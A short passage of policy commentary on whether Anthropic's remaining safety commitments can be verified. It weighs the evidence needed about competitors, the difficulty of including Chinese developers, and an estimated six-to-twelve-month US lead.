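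Anthropic's surviving promises lack that kind of visibility. The company must have strong evidence about *all* competitors with comparable models, and it admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether a promise applies. Evaluators working inside several companies could supply some of the evidence, but Chinese developers would be harder to include. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so an agreement among American companies alone could allow enough time to improve a classifier, but not to build security measures that take years.
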